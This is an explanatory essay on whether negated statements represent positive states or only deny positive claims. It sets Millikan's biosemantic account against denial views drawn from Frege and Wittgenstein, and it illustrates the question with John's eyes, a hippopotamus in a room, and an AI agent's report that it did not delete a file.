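# Whether Negated Statements Report Real States or Only Deny Positive Ones

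## What a negated statement says, and the two answers

English speakers express negation with "not", "no" and "never". In classical logic, negation turns a true statement into a false one and a false statement into a true one. How a negated statement relates to the world is harder to settle. "Snow is white" is true because of the colour of snow. "Snow is not green" is also true, but snow has no greenness for the statement to correspond to. If a positive statement corresponds to a positive fact, what does a negative statement correspond to? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) calls this difficulty the "paradox of negative judgment".

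One answer is that a true negated statement represents some other, positive state of the world, as "the snow is not black" might represent the snow being white. The other is that it only denies the positive claim. The choice matters to logic and metaphysics, and also to people who use AI systems, which now act on their behalf and then produce statements about what they did not do. A user who reads such a statement has reason to ask what, if anything, it describes.

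### Three sentences

The statement "John's eyes are not blue" does not specify what colour they are. But eyes have some colour, so anyone who learns that the statement is true can infer that John's are brown, green, grey or another colour. Some definite state of his eyes keeps them from being blue.

"There is no hippopotamus in the room" is different, because nothing in particular has to be in the room in place of the hippopotamus. The room may contain a desk and two philosophers, but they do not keep a hippopotamus out, and the sentence would be just as true if the room were empty. The example comes from a story about Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein. MacDonald (1993), in *Russell, Wittgenstein and the problem of the rhinoceros*, recounts that within weeks of their first meeting, Wittgenstein refused to admit it was certain that there was no rhinoceros in the room. Russell,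 half in jest, looked under the desks. Bookanista's *The rhinoceros in the room* mentions another version in which the animal is a hippopotamus.

The last example is "The agent did not delete the file". An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as producing text. An action record is a list of the actions an agent took, logged by the agent or the system around it. Deleting a file takes an instant, but the sentence covers a whole period of time without specifying whether that period is the last minute, the current task, or the entire life of the file. If the agent opened a spreadsheet at 10:02, that rules out very little, since it could have deleted the file at 10:03. Checking whether the file exists now doesn't settle the question either, because a file that is there may have been deleted and restored from a backup, and if the file is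 missing, a colleague may have deleted it.

The closest counterpart to the colour of John's eyes would be everything the agent did during the period. That is not quite enough, because one has to add that the agent did nothing else, which is itself a negated statement. For the same reason, an action record that shows no deletion supports the sentence only to the extent that the record is complete.

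### Representations and what makes them true

A representation presents the world as being a certain way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. Sentences, beliefs and maps are representations. The truth condition of a representation is the circumstance that has to hold for it to be true. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on theories that explain meaning by biological function, illustrates both terms with the alarm calls of monkeys. The call for a leopard makes monkeys run into trees, the call for an eagle makes them look up, and the call for a snake makes them look down. According to the chapter, these responses determine what each call represents, so a call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkey survive.

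This works well for "leopard", but it is less clear how it would work for "no leopard", which calls for no particular response. Animals also offer no example of negation to study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every human language has negation, but even complex systems of animal communication lack it.

A truthmaker is whatever in the world makes a statement true. It can be much more specific than the truth condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biosemantics and States of Affairs*, "A dog bit Johnny" is true on condition that some dog bit him, but if the dog was Rex, the truthmaker is Rex's biting Johnny. Someone who sees the tooth marks can know that the sentence is true without having heard of Rex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) makes the general point that a speaker may know that something is true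 without knowing everything about what makes it true, and that finding out often takes empirical research. So the brownness of John's eyes could be the truthmaker for "John's eyes are not blue" even though the sentence does not contain the word "brown" and the speaker has no idea what colour they are.

A philosopher can also say that some truths have no truthmaker. In *Unstable Truthmaking*, Asay and Baron examine a compromise on which "there are no unicorns" needs no truthmaker but "there are no unicorns in the Sydney Opera House" needs one. They argue that the compromise conflicts with plausible general principles about truthmaking. The hippopotamus sentence resembles the one about the opera house because it mentions a room.

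### Contraries, contradictories and the place of "not"

Two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. They are contradictories if exactly one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) traces the distinction to Aristotle. It gives "He is happy" and "He is sad" as an example of contraries, and "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting" as an example of contradictories.

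The word "not" can apply to the predicate, so that the speaker ascribes to John's eyes the property of being not-blue, or to the whole sentence, as in "It is not the case that John's eyes are blue". The two readings usually have the same truth value, but they differ when the subject does not exist. For Aristotle, if there is no Socrates, "Socrates is not-wise" is false because it ascribes a property to him, while the plain denial that Socrates is wise is true. The table applies this treatment to John, assuming that both his eyes have the same colour.

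| How things are | "John's eyes are blue" | "John's eyes are brown" | "John's eyes are not-blue" | "It is not the case that John's eyes are blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His eyes are blue | true | false | false | false |
| His eyes are brown | false | true | true | true |
| His eyes are green | false | false | true | true |
| There is no John | false | false | false | true |

"Blue" and "brown" are contraries because no row has both true, but both are false if John's eyes are green. "John's eyes are blue" and "It is not the case that John's eyes are blue" are contradictories because they have opposite truth values in every row. "Blue" and its predicate negation, "not-blue", also have opposite values as long as John exists. Both are false in the bottom row, where he doesn't exist, so strictly they are contraries.

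The table also shows that "John's eyes are brown" implies "John's eyes are not blue", but not the reverse. A statement can have many contraries with different truth conditions, whereas all its contradictories have the same truth condition. The logician Peter Geach made this point with "Every cat detests every dog", whose contraries include "No cat detests every dog" and "There is no dog that every cat detests".

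The bottom row may look like a curiosity, but a version of it can arise with the file. Suppose a user asks whether an agent deleted a certain file, and no such file ever existed. Russell's analysis of phrases of the form "the so-and-so" yields two readings of "The agent did not delete the file". Let *Fx* stand for "x is a file of the kind in question" and *Dx* for "the agent deleted x":

- ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ ¬Dx): there is exactly one such file, and the agent did not delete it.
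- ¬∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ Dx): it is not the case that there is exactly one such file and that the agent deleted it.

If there is no file, the agent's statement is false when "not" is within the description's scope and true when "not" governs the whole sentence. The statement can therefore be true on one reading and still leave the user believing in a file that never existed. Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson disagreed with Russell here, holding that both "The agent deleted the file" and its negation presuppose that the file exists. On Strawson's account, if there is no file, the question of whether either statement is true does not arise.

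English grammar does not show which negation a speaker means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, languages almost never put negation outside the sentence as a whole, as propositional logic does. It usually goes on or near the main verb.

### The positive-state view and the denial view

On the positive-state view, a true negated statement represents some actual state that excludes the one negated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Millikan holds this view of sentences like "John does not have blue eyes". She holds that whatever colour John's eyes have makes the sentence true, and that "not" itself stands for nothing. On her account, the sentence refers indefinitely to that colour, much as "a dog" refers indefinitely to Rex. The view is attractive partly because it needs only ordinary states of ordinary things.

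On the denial view, someone who says "not-p" is only rejecting p, or calling it false, and is not representing any further state. This fits common usage, since people commonly negate a claim that someone has made or might make. If a man announces out of the blue that his wife is not pregnant, his listeners will wonder who thought she was. Rejecting a sentence is not quite the same as calling it false, since people also reject sentences for other reasons. For example, someone who says "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" still believes that Volkswagens are cars.

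Defenders of the denial view can ask which state of the room excludes the hippopotamus. They can also point out that a speaker may understand and believe "John's eyes are not blue" without thinking of another colour. A listener who does think of one may be relying on background knowledge. Someone who knows that everyone in John's family has blue or brown eyes will conclude from the sentence that his are brown, by the inference "A or B; not A; therefore B". The same inference explains why "I don't believe it will rain" normally conveys "I believe it won't rain", because the listener assumes that the speaker has an opinion one way or the other. In both cases the positive conclusion needs a premise that the negated sentence does not contain, so the fact that listeners reach it is weak evidence for the positive-state view.

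Frege used negations inside conditionals to raise a difficulty for the version of the denial view on which "not" marks an act of rejecting. Someone who says "If the agent did not delete the file, the file is still in the folder" rejects nothing and need not know whether the agent deleted it. The version on which "not-p" means that p is false avoids this difficulty, because one can suppose that something is false as easily as one can assert it. But a defender of the positive-state view will then ask what the falsehood of p consists in. The truth table for negation does not explain this, since it shows only that "not-p" is true when p is false.

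A defender of the denial view may reply that the absence of the positive fact is enough to make a negated statement true. Oaklander (2005), in *Negative facts*, mentions a proposal of this kind, on which the absence is not itself a further fact. Russell instead accepted negative facts as part of the world.

The positive-state view must also say what makes a state positive. The presence or absence of "not" is a poor guide. "He is dead" contains no negation but arguably reports the lack of something, while "He isn't blind" contains one but arguably reports that he can see. Frege listed "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is not immortal", "Christ is mortal" and "Christ does not live forever", and asked which of these thoughts were affirmative and which negative. He concluded that logic had no use for the distinction.

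### Meaning, truth and production

Much of the dispute is easier to follow if we separate what a negated sentence means, what makes it true, and what goes on in whoever produces it. Russell and Wittgenstein's argument about a rhinoceros shows how easily these are confused. Wittgenstein's biographer Brian McGuinness took them to be arguing about whether any complex of things exists in virtue of there being no rhinoceros in the room, which is a question about truthmakers. MacDonald regards that reading as conjectural because Russell's letters offer no direct evidence for it, and suggests that Wittgenstein doubted whether Russell's sentence meaningfully asserted anything, which is a question about meaning. Looking under the desks is a good way to come to believe that the room contains no rhinoceros, but it answers neither question.

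A view may be right about one of these matters and wrong about another. Someone could accept the denial view that "John's eyes are not blue" means simply that it is false that they are blue, and also accept Millikan's view that their being brown makes the sentence true. Suppose psychologists found that people who hear the sentence first think of blue eyes and then discard the thought. That would be a discovery about processing, and John's eyes being brown could still be what makes the sentence true. If listeners instead pictured brown eyes straight away, it would not follow that "not blue" means "brown".

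Suppose two agents each output "I did not delete the file", and neither deleted it. One produced the sentence after checking a full record of its actions. The other produced it because sentences like it usually follow questions like the user's in its training text. Both outputs are true and have the same meaning, but only the one based on the record gives the user much reason to believe that the agent did not delete the file.

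## How a negated sentence can represent a positive state, on Millikan's account

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan's view of negation follows from her theory of representation, which she set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She treats sentences and beliefs much as a biologist treats organs. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did for the animals that had them. Similarly, on her account, what a sentence represents depends on how earlier sentences helped the people who used them. The theory is easiest to follow with honeybees, which communicate without words and, according to Millikan, without negation.

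### The bee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the other bees fly off in a direction that depends on the dance. In Millikan's terms, the dance is a representation and the dancing bee is its producer. Its consumers are the watching bees, or the mechanisms inside them that convert what they see into a direction of flight.

On Millikan's account, what a bee's dance represents depends on its proper function, which is roughly whatever earlier dances did that explains why bees still dance. Bees still dance because enough past dances led other bees to nectar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we could not discover what a dance represents by averaging where the watching bees go, because some dances are defective and a high wind can keep the bees from reaching the nectar. A thing can have a proper function that it rarely performs. Very few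 sperm ever fertilise an ovum, but fertilisation is still their function, because there would be no sperm today if none had ever done so.

The content of a bee's dance depends on what had to be true for past dances to succeed. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, explain that Millikan's "Normal conditions" are those that a minimal, general explanation of past success has to mention. Oxygen is one such condition, since bees cannot fly without it, but dances do not represent oxygen because nothing about it varies with the dance. The location of the nectar relative to the hive and the sun does vary with the dance. This correspondence is the mapping rule, the way a representation must correspond to the world to do its job in the normal way. Because the rule covers every possible dance, even a dance no bee has performed before represents a definite location.

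A bee's dance is true if there is nectar where the mapping rule places it, regardless of how the bee came to perform the dance. Millikan defends the same point for human beliefs. Someone may conclude from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room when he happens to be there. The belief is then true, and it serves a person who wants to talk to Dennett as well as a properly grounded belief would.

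Some philosophers doubt that we can learn about truth by studying bees. Michael Rescorla argues that psychologists need truth conditions to explain human behaviour, but that biologists don't need them to explain the behaviour of bees and bacteria. Millikan replies that her critics have not explained, without circular reasoning, what truth conditions contribute to psychology that they don't contribute to the study of bees. On her account, truth conditions help explain in both cases how an individual's behaviour comes to fit its surroundings.

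### The argument from actual states

In her 1984 book, Millikan supposes that a device of language normally spreads "only because it has served a describable, stable function or set of functions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a scout who returns to a band of hunter-gatherers and reports a herd of deer or a dangerous cat. If such reports had never corresponded to actual deer or cats, the band would have gained nothing by listening. Enough of the reports had to be true to make listening worthwhile, but most of them could have been false.

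Applied to negation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Sentences of a given kind stay in use because enough earlier ones helped speakers and hearers by corresponding to the world.
2. To explain that help is to give a causal explanation, and only actual states of affairs cause anything. If John has brown eyes, the merely possible state of his having blue ones has no effects.
3. The mapping rules for sentences therefore pair true sentences with actual states.
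4. Negated sentences have stayed in use for the same reason as other sentences.
5. A true negated sentence therefore maps onto an actual state.

When "John's eyes are not blue" is true, the natural candidate for the state it represents is the colour his eyes actually have.

Similarly, Millikan holds that a false sentence is defective, as a blind eye is, and represents nothing. It still has a meaning, because mapping rules determine what it would have to correspond to in order to be true. If John's eyes are brown, "John's eyes are blue" does not represent a non-actual state of his eyes being blue, so "not" has no such state to cancel.

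The most doubtful step is the assumption that negated sentences have been useful in the same way as positive ones. Millikan thinks some sentences are useful for other reasons, as her treatment of identity will show. Someone could therefore accept everything she says about bees and scouts but hold that "not" has survived because it gets hearers to give up false beliefs. The argument establishes only that if a true negated sentence represents a state, that state is actual. It does not rule out Russell's negative facts, which he took to be actual, but anyone who uses them here has to explain how a negative fact could cause anything.

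### How "not" acts on the predicate

"Gato's eyes are yellow" and "Raja's eyes are yellow" map onto two different states, but the same feature occurs in both. On Millikan's account, the word "yellow" gets its mapping rule from this recurring feature. "Not blue" is harder to treat this way. The eyes that people have correctly described as not blue include brown, green and grey ones. These have no colour in common, but each has a colour that excludes blue.

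Millikan concludes that "not", rather than standing for an extra element in the state, changes how the predicate maps, so that "not blue" can map onto any colour that excludes blue. In *Some Different Ways to Think* (2008) she writes, "Explicit negation is indefinite contrariety." Nicholas Shea, in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*, gives the example "Hemara is not tall", which represents her height as one of the heights that a person who is not tall can have.

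The comparison with "A dog bit Johnny" becomes clearer in symbols. Let *R* be the range of properties to which *F* belongs, as blue belongs to the range of colours:

- "*a* is not *F*" is true if and only if ∃G (G ∈ R ∧ G excludes F ∧ Ga): *a* has some property in the range that excludes *F*.
- "A dog bit Johnny" is true if and only if ∃x (x is a dog ∧ x bit Johnny): something is a dog and bit him.

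Both conditions begin with "there is some", so neither sentence specifies which dog or colour. The truthmaker can therefore change while the meaning stays the same. If John dyed his irises from brown to green, "John's eyes are not blue" would still be true, but because they were green instead of brown.

This condition agrees with ordinary negation only if the properties in the range exclude one another, so that anything brown all over is not blue, and the thing in question has some property in the range, so that if it isn't blue, it has another colour. Eyes always have a colour and people always have a height, so in these cases "not" can form the contradictory of a sentence and still represent a positive state. The condition differs from ordinary negation for things that have no property in the range.

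This account may seem circular, because "F excludes G" seems to mean that nothing can be both F and G, and "nothing" is a negative word. Millikan answers that exclusion is a relation in nature that held between colours before any creature could represent it, and that "not" came later as a way of representing it. Russell and Raphael Demos disagreed about whether incompatibility can be basic in this way or is itself something negative.

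### Why properties come in ranges

The account needs every property to have contraries, and Millikan argues for this without relying on negation, by considering when two predicates stand for the same property. Pieces of gold all have the same electrical conductivity and the same colour. If properties were identical whenever natural law gave them the same instances, it would be hard to explain why the conductivity of gold and its colour are two properties. Millikan answers that the whole range of conductivities does not correspond to the whole range of colours. Part of what it is to be a certain conductivity is to be one value among others that exclude it.

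Millikan's view conflicts with that of the logical atomists, who held that the most basic states of affairs are independent of one another. If colours are basic properties with contraries, states of affairs involving them are not independent, because an object that is red all over cannot also be green all over.

It also leads her to deny that existence and self-identity are properties. Nothing could have a property incompatible with its being itself, so self-identity has no contraries. Existence has none either, since there is no condition a thing could be in instead of existing. For the same reason, being identical with Socrates is not a property.

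According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan holds that "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" gets a hearer who has separate concepts of Twain and Clemens to merge them, but does not represent anything. Ryder and colleagues compare merging the concepts to merging two folders, but they also say that the sentence has a truth condition, namely that the two names refer to the same thing. These descriptions of her view are hard to reconcile. If the sentence is true because the names share a referent, one can ask why it does not represent that state.

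Denials of identity raise a further problem. "Mark Twain is not Jane Austen" cannot mean that Twain has some contrary of being identical with Austen, because Millikan does not think there is any such property. By analogy with her treatment of the positive sentence, its function would be to make hearers keep two concepts separate. "Not" would then represent a contrary state in some sentences and do something different in others.

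Charles Nussbaum uses Millikan's ranges to explain the law of noncontradiction, the principle that nothing is both F and not-F. In *Craning the Ultimate Skyhook*, published in a volume edited by Ryder and colleagues, he asks why the world always obeys this law. He argues that several answers fail, including modal realism, on which other possible worlds are as real as ours. On the answer he attributes to Millikan, natural law, not logic, makes the members of a range exclude one another. A negated sentence asserts a particular exclusion, and the law of noncontradiction represents the general pattern rather than a rule the world obeys.

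Millikan accepts most of this and describes the law as a hypothesis "about a certain kind of skeletal structure to be sought". She disagrees with Nussbaum about how people came to reason with it. He suggests the capacity developed gradually from the ways perception is already sensitive to exclusion. Millikan doubts this because perception does not have a subject and a predicate. She regards the law as a high-level theoretical postulate that evolution built into us.

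The weak point in this part of the theory is natural necessity. Millikan says that properties have their contraries by natural necessity, but she rejects merely possible states and so cannot use them to explain what that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that her programme is incomplete without an account of natural necessity. In her reply to Nussbaum, she grounds necessity in the structure of the world, but not possibility. She thinks "P is possible" has no truth condition and serves only to move the mind in a certain direction. This lets her avoid merely possible states, but it does not explain why brown excludes blue.

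### What bees cannot represent

Millikan points out that every English sentence has a negation, whereas "bees have no way of saying where there isn't any nectar". Two bee dances also can't conflict, because if they represent nectar in different places, there may well be nectar in both.

A bee's failure to dance for a certain place does not represent that there is no nectar there, because the bee may not have visited it. Similarly, a log with no entry for a deletion differs from a log with an entry recording that no deletion took place.

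The bee dance is also what Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, calls a representation that faces two ways, because it both describes where the nectar is and directs the other bees to go there. It is therefore unclear what a "no nectar" dance would be for. It could direct bees away from one place, but they would still need to know where to fly instead.

According to Millikan, an animal begins to need negation when it forms beliefs about things it is not currently acting on, because it then needs a way to discover its mistakes. She imagines someone who put balm on a wound yesterday and infers that the wound will have closed by today, but when he looks, it is open. To learn from this, he has to recognise that a wound cannot be both open and closed. Failing to see that it is closed would not be enough, and neither would an image of an open wound, if nothing connected that image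 with the belief it conflicts with. The words themselves do not supply this connection, since, as Millikan observes, "red" and "blue" are no more contrary to each other as words than "red" and "square".

She therefore thinks that an animal must first be able to represent that two states exclude each other, and that it shows this ability by going back and correcting how it formed its beliefs. Explicit negation is a further step, because it represents that some contrary holds without specifying which. If this order is right, it gives some support to the positive-state view, since "not" would be built out of a grasp of particular exclusions, such as between open and closed. But Millikan argues for this order a priori. She describes her essay as a survey of ways a creature might represent the world, and says that empirical work will change our ideas of what is possible.

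According to Papineau (2002), Millikan also distinguishes properties from what she calls substances, which include individuals, stuffs such as gold and kinds such as cats. In her view, properties exclude one another in a way that substances do not, so a creature needs negation to identify properties but not to identify substances. More recently, in *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, Millikan has suggested that humans may be the only animals that think about facts. She relies on the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent years trying to teach a chimpanzee sign language and concluded that apes sign only to get rewards. If she is right, animal communication lacks statements altogether, which would explain why it lacks negation.

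### Consistency testers

Bees consume a dance by flying somewhere, but many human beliefs never lead to any action. Someone who reads that monotremes are egg-laying mammals may never act on it. Since Millikan thinks that the content of a representation depends on its consumer, she needs a consumer for beliefs like this one. She proposes that people have a mechanism, which she calls a consistency tester, that checks their judgements against one another.

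Shea gives Millikan's reasons for thinking that we test concepts in thought and not only in action. Acting on a confused concept can be fatal. When an action fails, it is hard to tell which of the many beliefs behind it was wrong. People also acquire too many concepts too quickly to test each one by acting on it.

Suppose someone has met Hemara only on video calls and thinks she is tall. He then meets her in person and judges that she is short. Because he knows that a person cannot be both, he can tell that he has made a mistake. He would have noticed nothing wrong if he had judged her to be tall and clever. The mistake may be in how he recognises Hemara or how he judges height. In general, if a person judges by one route that a thing is F and by another that it is not-F, that is a sign that at least one of the concepts involved is faulty. Shea quotes Millikan's 1984 formulation that "the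 law of noncontradiction is, in the first instance, a concept tester".

The fault may be a concept that mixes up two things, rather than a false belief about one. In Shea's example, someone has a concept of an actor and musician called John Baker. The songs are introspective and very political, but in public appearances Baker is bombastic and takes no interest in politics. Eventually the person realises that there are two John Bakers. Until then, his concept had mixed up information about both, and repeatedly checking whether "John Baker" was political would not have given a stable answer.

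In practice, the test often leaves more possible sources of error than Millikan suggests. Shea imagines a chemist who measures the boiling point of a clear liquid and infers that it is ethanol, when it is methanol and the thermometer reads too high. A conflict with a later test would not show whether the error lay in the concept of ethanol, the thermometer or one of the inferences in between.

Robert Rupert objected in 1999 that the proposal is circular. A consistency tester succeeds when it correctly finds that two judgements agree, which requires them to have content, but Millikan says they get their content from the tester's past successes. Shea replies that we can describe the mechanism without mentioning content. It recognises when the same inner representation occurs twice, and when it occurs once with a negation and once without, much as a computer can match two strings of characters.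 Manolo Martinez also objected, in 2013, that nothing in Millikan's theory determines whether the mechanism tests for consistency in general or only for consistency among judgements about things the thinker has had causal contact with. Shea accepts that this is a problem for Millikan's theory of content, but not for the hypothesis that people have such a mechanism.

Shea's reply to Rupert has a consequence for negation that Shea does not discuss. If a consistency tester recognises "not" by its form, it would react to "F" and "not-F" in the same way whether "not-F" represented a contrary of F or only rejected F. Evidence that consistency testers exist would then not support the view that negated sentences represent positive states.

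The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. In experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat, people answered the same question on several occasions. They were more confident of answers they gave consistently, and their confidence tracked consistency better than accuracy. Koriat found this with general knowledge, word matching, social attitudes and perceptual comparisons. Other researchers have found that people can tolerate inconsistent judgements made in different contexts. Shea thinks this fits Millikan's proposal, because Millikan thinks the tester works on current judgements rather than everything a person believes.

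Studies of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer provide similar evidence. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and many people first think the ball costs ten cents. People report a weaker feeling of being right about such puzzles, and the weaker the feeling, the longer they spend rethinking their answer. But Millikan also predicts that detecting an inconsistency makes a person less inclined to use the concepts involved or to apply them in the same way. Shea knows of no experiment that tests this directly. He and his colleagues found that people prefer to base inferences on concepts in which they have high confidence, but did not test the effect of inconsistency. He suggests finding out which cues people use to apply a concept, giving them evidence that invites a contrary judgement, and then checking whether they rely less on those cues.

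Shea concludes that there is good evidence that people monitor their judgements for consistency, but little evidence for the effect on concepts that makes Millikan's hypothesis distinctive. Her theory of content could still hold without that effect, since she allows that some concepts get their content by guiding action directly. Shea also suggests that the mechanism may not need negation. If someone knows that tall and short exclude each other, judging that Hemara is short after judging that she is tall may be enough to produce an error signal. This fits Millikan's later essay, in which thinkers grasp exclusion before they grasp "not", better than it fits the 1984 version, which requires them to have negation already.

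### Three test cases

Suppose John's eyes are brown, and a speaker knows only that they are not blue. Millikan can argue that her sentence "John's eyes are not blue" still represents their brownness, because the meaning of an expression in a public language depends on its function in communication, not on the speaker's images or thoughts.

A critic might add that the colour brown plays no part in making the sentence useful. A hearer looking for John in a crowd can ignore the blue-eyed men, and this would help him just as much if John's eyes were green. But on any particular occasion John's eyes have one colour, and the light they actually reflect lets the hearer tell them apart from blue ones. This is a good reason to count their brownness as the truthmaker, though not to think that the sentence means anything more specific than that they have some colour other than blue. Millikan does not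 claim that it does.

"Seven is not green" is a harder case for Millikan's account. As Shea explains the account, properties exclude one another as properties of a common subject, the way tall and short exclude each other in a person. Seven has no colour, so it has no colour that excludes green, yet most people would call the sentence true.

Millikan could say that in "Seven is not green," the contrary of being green is being a number. That would give the sentence a positive truthmaker, but being green and being a number are not alternatives within one range, as being green and being brown are. If any two incompatible properties counted as members of one range, ranges could no longer explain incompatibility. It would fit the rest of her theory better to say that the sentence, like "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens," does not represent a state and has some other function. This is plausible, since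 people have little use for the sentence except to correct someone who is confused about what numbers are. But then the account of "not" as indefinite contrariety covers only some of the sentences that contain the word.

That reply is much less attractive for "There is no hippopotamus in the room". Someone deciding whether it is safe to go in can use this sentence, and its usefulness depends on what the room is like. But the sentence denies that something exists, and on Millikan's view existence has no contraries.

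Millikan holds that the general sentence "All raccoons have intestines" is true because this raccoon has intestines, that one has them, and so on for each raccoon. We could similarly read the hippopotamus sentence as meaning that everything in the room is something other than a hippopotamus. The desk would help make it true by having properties that no hippopotamus has, and so would the philosophers. An empty room would be a problem for this reading, because Millikan agrees with Aristotle that "All raccoons have intestines" presupposes that there are raccoons.

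A more serious problem is that the desk and the philosophers could be in the same states with a hippopotamus in the room, so their states do not guarantee that the sentence is true. Russell and the Australian philosopher David Armstrong would add a totality fact, namely that these are all the things in the room. Millikan rejects such facts. She argues that the existing raccoons merely happen to make "All raccoons have intestines" true, since it would also have been true if there had been more raccoons with intestines. She is right that the sentence could be true without those particular states, but this does not show that the states are enough to make it true. An extra raccoon without intestines would make the sentence false without changing the states of the others.

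A better reply on her behalf would start from the regions of the room rather than the things in it. Each region contains air, wood, a philosopher or something else that keeps a hippopotamus from filling it at the same time. A hippopotamus that came in would have to displace some of this, so the state of at least one region would change. This also works for a room without furniture, and even for a vacuum if being empty counts as a positive state, though a defender of negative facts would dispute that it does. The reply still assumes that we have included every region of the room, but that is a much smaller assumption than that we have listed everything in it.

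Ryder and colleagues mention an example by Paul Pietroski that raises the same issue for much simpler representations. A creature responds to the light of dawn with an inner state that, on Millikan's theory, means "no predators this way". The state is useful because the creature meets no predators when it acts on it, so an absence seems to explain its success. Millikan objects that the example attributes to the whole creature a content that belongs only to a part of it, but this objection does not remove the absence from the explanation. To keep the positive-state view, she would have to find something positive about the path that explains why the creature survives, such as what occupies each stretch of ground where a predator might have been.

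## How "not" can work as denial

A defender of the denial view can accept that there is no hippopotamus in the room without having to find anything there that keeps it out. The view covers two proposals about "not". On the operator version, "not" reverses truth value, so the content of "not-p" is only that p is false. On the rejection version, "not" comes from people's act of rejecting claims, as when they answer a question with "no".

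### Reversing truth value

Logic textbooks treat "not" as an operator that turns a statement into another that is true exactly when the original is false. To understand "John's eyes are not blue", a person has to understand "John's eyes are blue" and know that the two sentences have opposite truth values. Because the result is itself a statement, "not" can apply to it again, which restores the original truth value.

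Millikan's "not" changes how a predicate maps onto the world, whereas the operator applies to a whole statement, even when the negative word is attached grammatically to only part of it. Frege (1919), in *Negation*, gives the example of calling a man uncelebrated. The "un-" belongs to the adjective, but the remark means it is false that the man is celebrated, and it could serve as a negative answer to the question of whether he is. Frege allows that negation sometimes covers only part of a thought, but he doesn't think the position of the negative syllable proves that it does.

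In remark 4.0621 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein wrote that nothing in reality corresponds to the sign "~", the logical symbol for "not", because "p" and "~p" could swap meanings. For example, a community could say "John's eyes are blue" when we would say that they are not blue, and "John's eyes are not blue" when we would say that they are, and still describe his eyes as well as we do. Their true sentences would contain "not" where ours lack it, so "not" cannot name anything in the eyes.

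Wittgenstein added that "p" and "~p" have opposite senses but that the same reality corresponds to both. If John's eyes are brown, that one state of affairs makes "John's eyes are blue" false and "John's eyes are not blue" true. In remark 5.44, he also argued from double negation that "~" does not stand for an object. If it did, "~~p" would be about that object and "p" would not, so the two would say different things, but he took them to say the same thing.

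Remark 4.0621 does not favour the denial view over Millikan's, because she also holds that "not" stands for nothing. One can accept the remark and still ask whether the whole sentence "John's eyes are not blue" represents the brownness of his eyes or says only that the claim that they are blue is false.

The operator version can also explain "not" only to someone who already knows what it is for a claim to be false, and it does not explain how anyone learns this. Defenders of the rejection version start from the simpler skill of saying no to other people. This idea is older than the logic that now supports it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French philosopher Henri Bergson held in 1911 that negation is necessarily "of a pedagogical and social nature".

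### Frege's argument against a separate act of denial

Frege argued against the idea that people judge in two opposite ways, by affirming and by denying. He called the content of a yes-or-no question a "thought". Grasping a thought is different from judging it to be true, since an investigator may work for years to answer a question she already understands. Asserting a sentence is the outward expression of judging.

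Frege argues against the view that affirming joins the parts of a thought and denying separates them. The members of a jury must all understand the same question before they answer it, and their verdict cannot change what the question was. If "no" took the thought apart, the jury would have nothing left to find false. Frege compares the supposed separation to cutting up a written sentence with scissors. A second negation would then have to put the pieces back together, like a sword that could heal the limbs it had cut off. Someone who negated "The Schneekoppe is higher than the Brocken" twice might carelessly end up with "The Brocken is higher than the Schneekoppe".

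This disposes of one picture of denial, but a person could give up the picture and still think that denying is a separate act. Frege's main argument against that idea uses an inference about where a suspect was when a murder took place:

1. If the accused was not in Berlin, he did not commit the murder.
2. The accused was not in Berlin.
3. Therefore, he did not commit the murder.

Suppose denial is an act of its own, and we use the words "it is false that" only to perform it. The second premise becomes "It is false that the accused was in Berlin". We cannot rewrite the if-clause of the first premise in the same way, because someone who asserts a conditional does not assert or deny its if-clause. The "not" in the if-clause must therefore be part of the thought.

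The inference now has a gap. It worked because the second premise affirmed the thought in the if-clause. In the rewritten version, the second premise contains the thought that the accused *was* in Berlin, and the speaker denies it. Frege argues that anyone who still counts the inference as valid is treating the second premise as containing the negative thought. He concludes that a negative answer is an ordinary judgement, in which a person accepts the contradictory thought as true.

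Frege supports this by comparing the inference with one about Rome: if the accused was in Rome, he did not commit the murder; he was in Rome; therefore, he did not commit it. The two inferences look like instances of a single principle, and they are if there is only one way of judging. Frege also counts the basic notions each theory needs. A theory with two ways of judging needs assertion, denial, and a word such as "not" for sentences that nobody is asserting. His own theory needs only assertion and the negative word.

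In *Assertion* (1965), Peter Geach made this a general point, which he credited to Frege. A sentence can occur asserted or unasserted without changing its meaning, so we cannot explain what a word means just by describing what people do when they assert sentences that contain it. Geach used the point against philosophers who held that to call an action bad is simply to condemn it. Someone can say "If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad" without condemning either action. But "bad" must have the same meaning there as in "Tormenting the cat is bad", or the two sentences would not together imply that getting your little brother to do it is bad.

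People sometimes even assert conditionals whose if-clauses they reject. Hewitt describes someone reasoning hypothetically with an opponent who believes P. She can assert "If P, then Q" even though she is committed to denying P, perhaps because she expects the opponent to find Q unacceptable. Her if-clause cannot be an act of assertion, just as the if-clause about Berlin is not an act of denial.

### The signed sentences of Smiley and Rumfitt

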